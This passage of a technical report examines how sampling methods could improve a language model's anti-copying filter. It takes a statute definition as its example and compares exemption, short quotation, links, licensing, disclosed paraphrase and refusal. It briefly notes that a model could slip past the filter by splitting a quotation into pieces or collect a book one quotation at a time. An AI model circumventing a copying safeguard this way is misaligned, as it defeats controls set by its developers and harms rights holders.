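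Dang and colleagues reduce the number of drafts needed by improving how the model writes each one. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model, to imitate the language model. Because this model is simple, software can use it to calculate exactly how likely each next token is when the finished text must follow the rules. The software combines these probabilities with the language model's own, then reweights the drafts to correct for the simpler model's mistakes.

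This raised accuracy on SQL questions from 65.4% to 67.9% with four drafts and from 67.2% to 69.1% with eight, but lowered it from 59.8% to 56.2% with one. The test had only 500 questions, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance. Writing took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long as it did without a constraint, while masking took 1.08 times as long. The simpler model also needs two to five hours of training on a graphics processor. In the one test on ordinary language, GPT-2 Large had to write sentences containing given keywords. Its sentences overlapped more with the reference sentences than the ones it wrote with masking did.

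### Could these methods improve an anti-copying filter?

None of these studies tested a blocklist. Park et al. and Özgü et al. tested only grammars, and Li et al. tested only program code and grammars. In principle, the methods could still work with a blocklist. ASAp requires a rule that software can check from left to right, and a blocklist of ten-word runs meets that requirement because once a run has been copied, later words can't undo it.

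ASAp's corrections apply to one prompt, so the method would have to start again with each new question. Dang and colleagues' method requires the rule to be written as a *finite automaton*, a table of states that records how much of a forbidden sequence the text has completed. For an article of 1,000 tokens and a limit of ten, that table has at most about 9,000 states, fewer than the 32,000 in their SQL test. For a blocklist drawn from a whole training set, the table would be far too large.

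Going back looks more practical. In AdapTrack's tests, limiting how far the software could go back to between two and eight tokens gave nearly the full benefit, but those tests involved short function names. To rebuild a sentence after nine copied words, the software may have to go back at least nine tokens.

Even a perfect sampling method would be limited by the filter's weaknesses. When the filter blocks an exact copy, the model's most probable permitted text may be a near copy with one word changed, and a perfect method would still produce it most often. Better sampling makes an accurate rewording more likely than masking does, but it can't check accuracy, so it may still produce a copy with a wrong date.

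### When no permitted wording is faithful

Sometimes the user needs the exact words that the filter blocks. Suppose an Act contains this invented definition: "'Vehicle' means a wheeled conveyance used on a road, including a bicycle but not a wheelchair." A user asks for the definition word for word, but the filter's blocklist contains a law book that reprints it. A filter that blocks ten-word matches would reject the tenth word, "including". The model might then write "excluding", which reverses the rule for cyclists.

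Better sampling could produce a good paraphrase, but the user asked for the exact text, and the rule forbids every answer that gives it unbroken. The designer has six other choices:

| Choice | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Exempt the text | The full definition |
| Quote briefly | The Act defines a vehicle as "a wheeled conveyance used on a road, including a bicycle but not a wheelchair" |
| Link to the source | A bicycle counts as a vehicle and a wheelchair does not, with a link to the definition |
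| License the text | The full definition with the law book's notes |
| Disclose the change | A paraphrase, with a notice that the Act uses different words |
| Decline | A notice that the system can't quote the passage, and the number of the section |

An exemption is right when anyone may use the text, or when a name, number or fixed term has no substitute. Leaving the Act off the blocklist isn't enough here, because the law book would still trigger the filter. The software would have to check each match against an official collection of legislation and allow any that appear there. That collection has to be current, or the user may get a repealed definition.

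The filter could allow a name or a date and block the next ordinary word instead. This lengthens the copied run by a few words, but a protected table made up mostly of names and figures might then be copied in full. Yahoo made this kind of exemption when it changed its mail filter to leave "medieval" alone.

Exempting tokens from a watermark makes it harder to detect. Ye and colleagues tested fixes that leave some tokens unmarked to protect facts. If such a fix exempts a fifth of the tokens and the detector can't identify which ones, the surplus of green tokens falls by a fifth, while the chance variation stays about the same. The detector then needs about 1.56 times as much text (1/0.8²), or roughly 310 tokens instead of 200.

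A short attributed quotation works when the exact words matter and there are few of them. The quotation in the table has 14 words, just within the limit in Claude's search instructions. A ten-word filter would still block it unless the developer also exempted attributed quotations, and a model trained with ParaPO would need its quotation setting switched on. If the limit applies only to each answer, a user could collect a whole book one quotation at a time, so the system also needs a limit on the total quoted from each source. The model could instead pass the filter by splitting the definition into two seven-word quotations, but it could reproduce a novel the same way.

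A link is best when the source is open to the reader, as legislation usually is. Copilot can show links to the files that its suggestions match. A link adds no copying, but the reader has to take another step. It is also little use in a spoken answer or when it leads to a paywall. The system should take the address from a page it has retrieved, because a model that writes one from memory may invent it.

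A licence makes sense when many users need protected text and its owner is willing to license it. OpenAI's agreement with the Financial Times, announced in April 2024, covers attributed summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT. In the statute example, the developer would license the law book's notes, since the text of the Act isn't under copyright in the United States. The developer must also remove licensed works from the blocklist, or the filter will keep blocking them.

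A notice that the wording has changed is enough when the user needs only the general meaning. It would help someone who wants to know whether bicycles count, but not a lawyer drafting a claim, and it doesn't correct a wrong paraphrase. The notice must appear only on answers that the filter altered, because readers soon ignore a warning that appears under every answer. Yahoo's later filter made its changes visible by turning "eval" into "_eval".

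A model should decline to give the text when a wrong word could do harm and the other choices are unavailable, for example with a long contract clause from a paid database. Copilot, Gemini and BloomScrub can all withhold text. A refusal copies nothing but gives the user less than any other choice, so the model should at least explain why the text is missing and where to find it.

Exempting the statute from the limit serves the user best and carries little copying risk, because the text is free to use. If the software can't confirm this, a short quotation with a link is next best. Even a refusal is better than letting the model put "excluding a bicycle" in quotation marks, because a cyclist who relied on those words would believe the Act did not apply.
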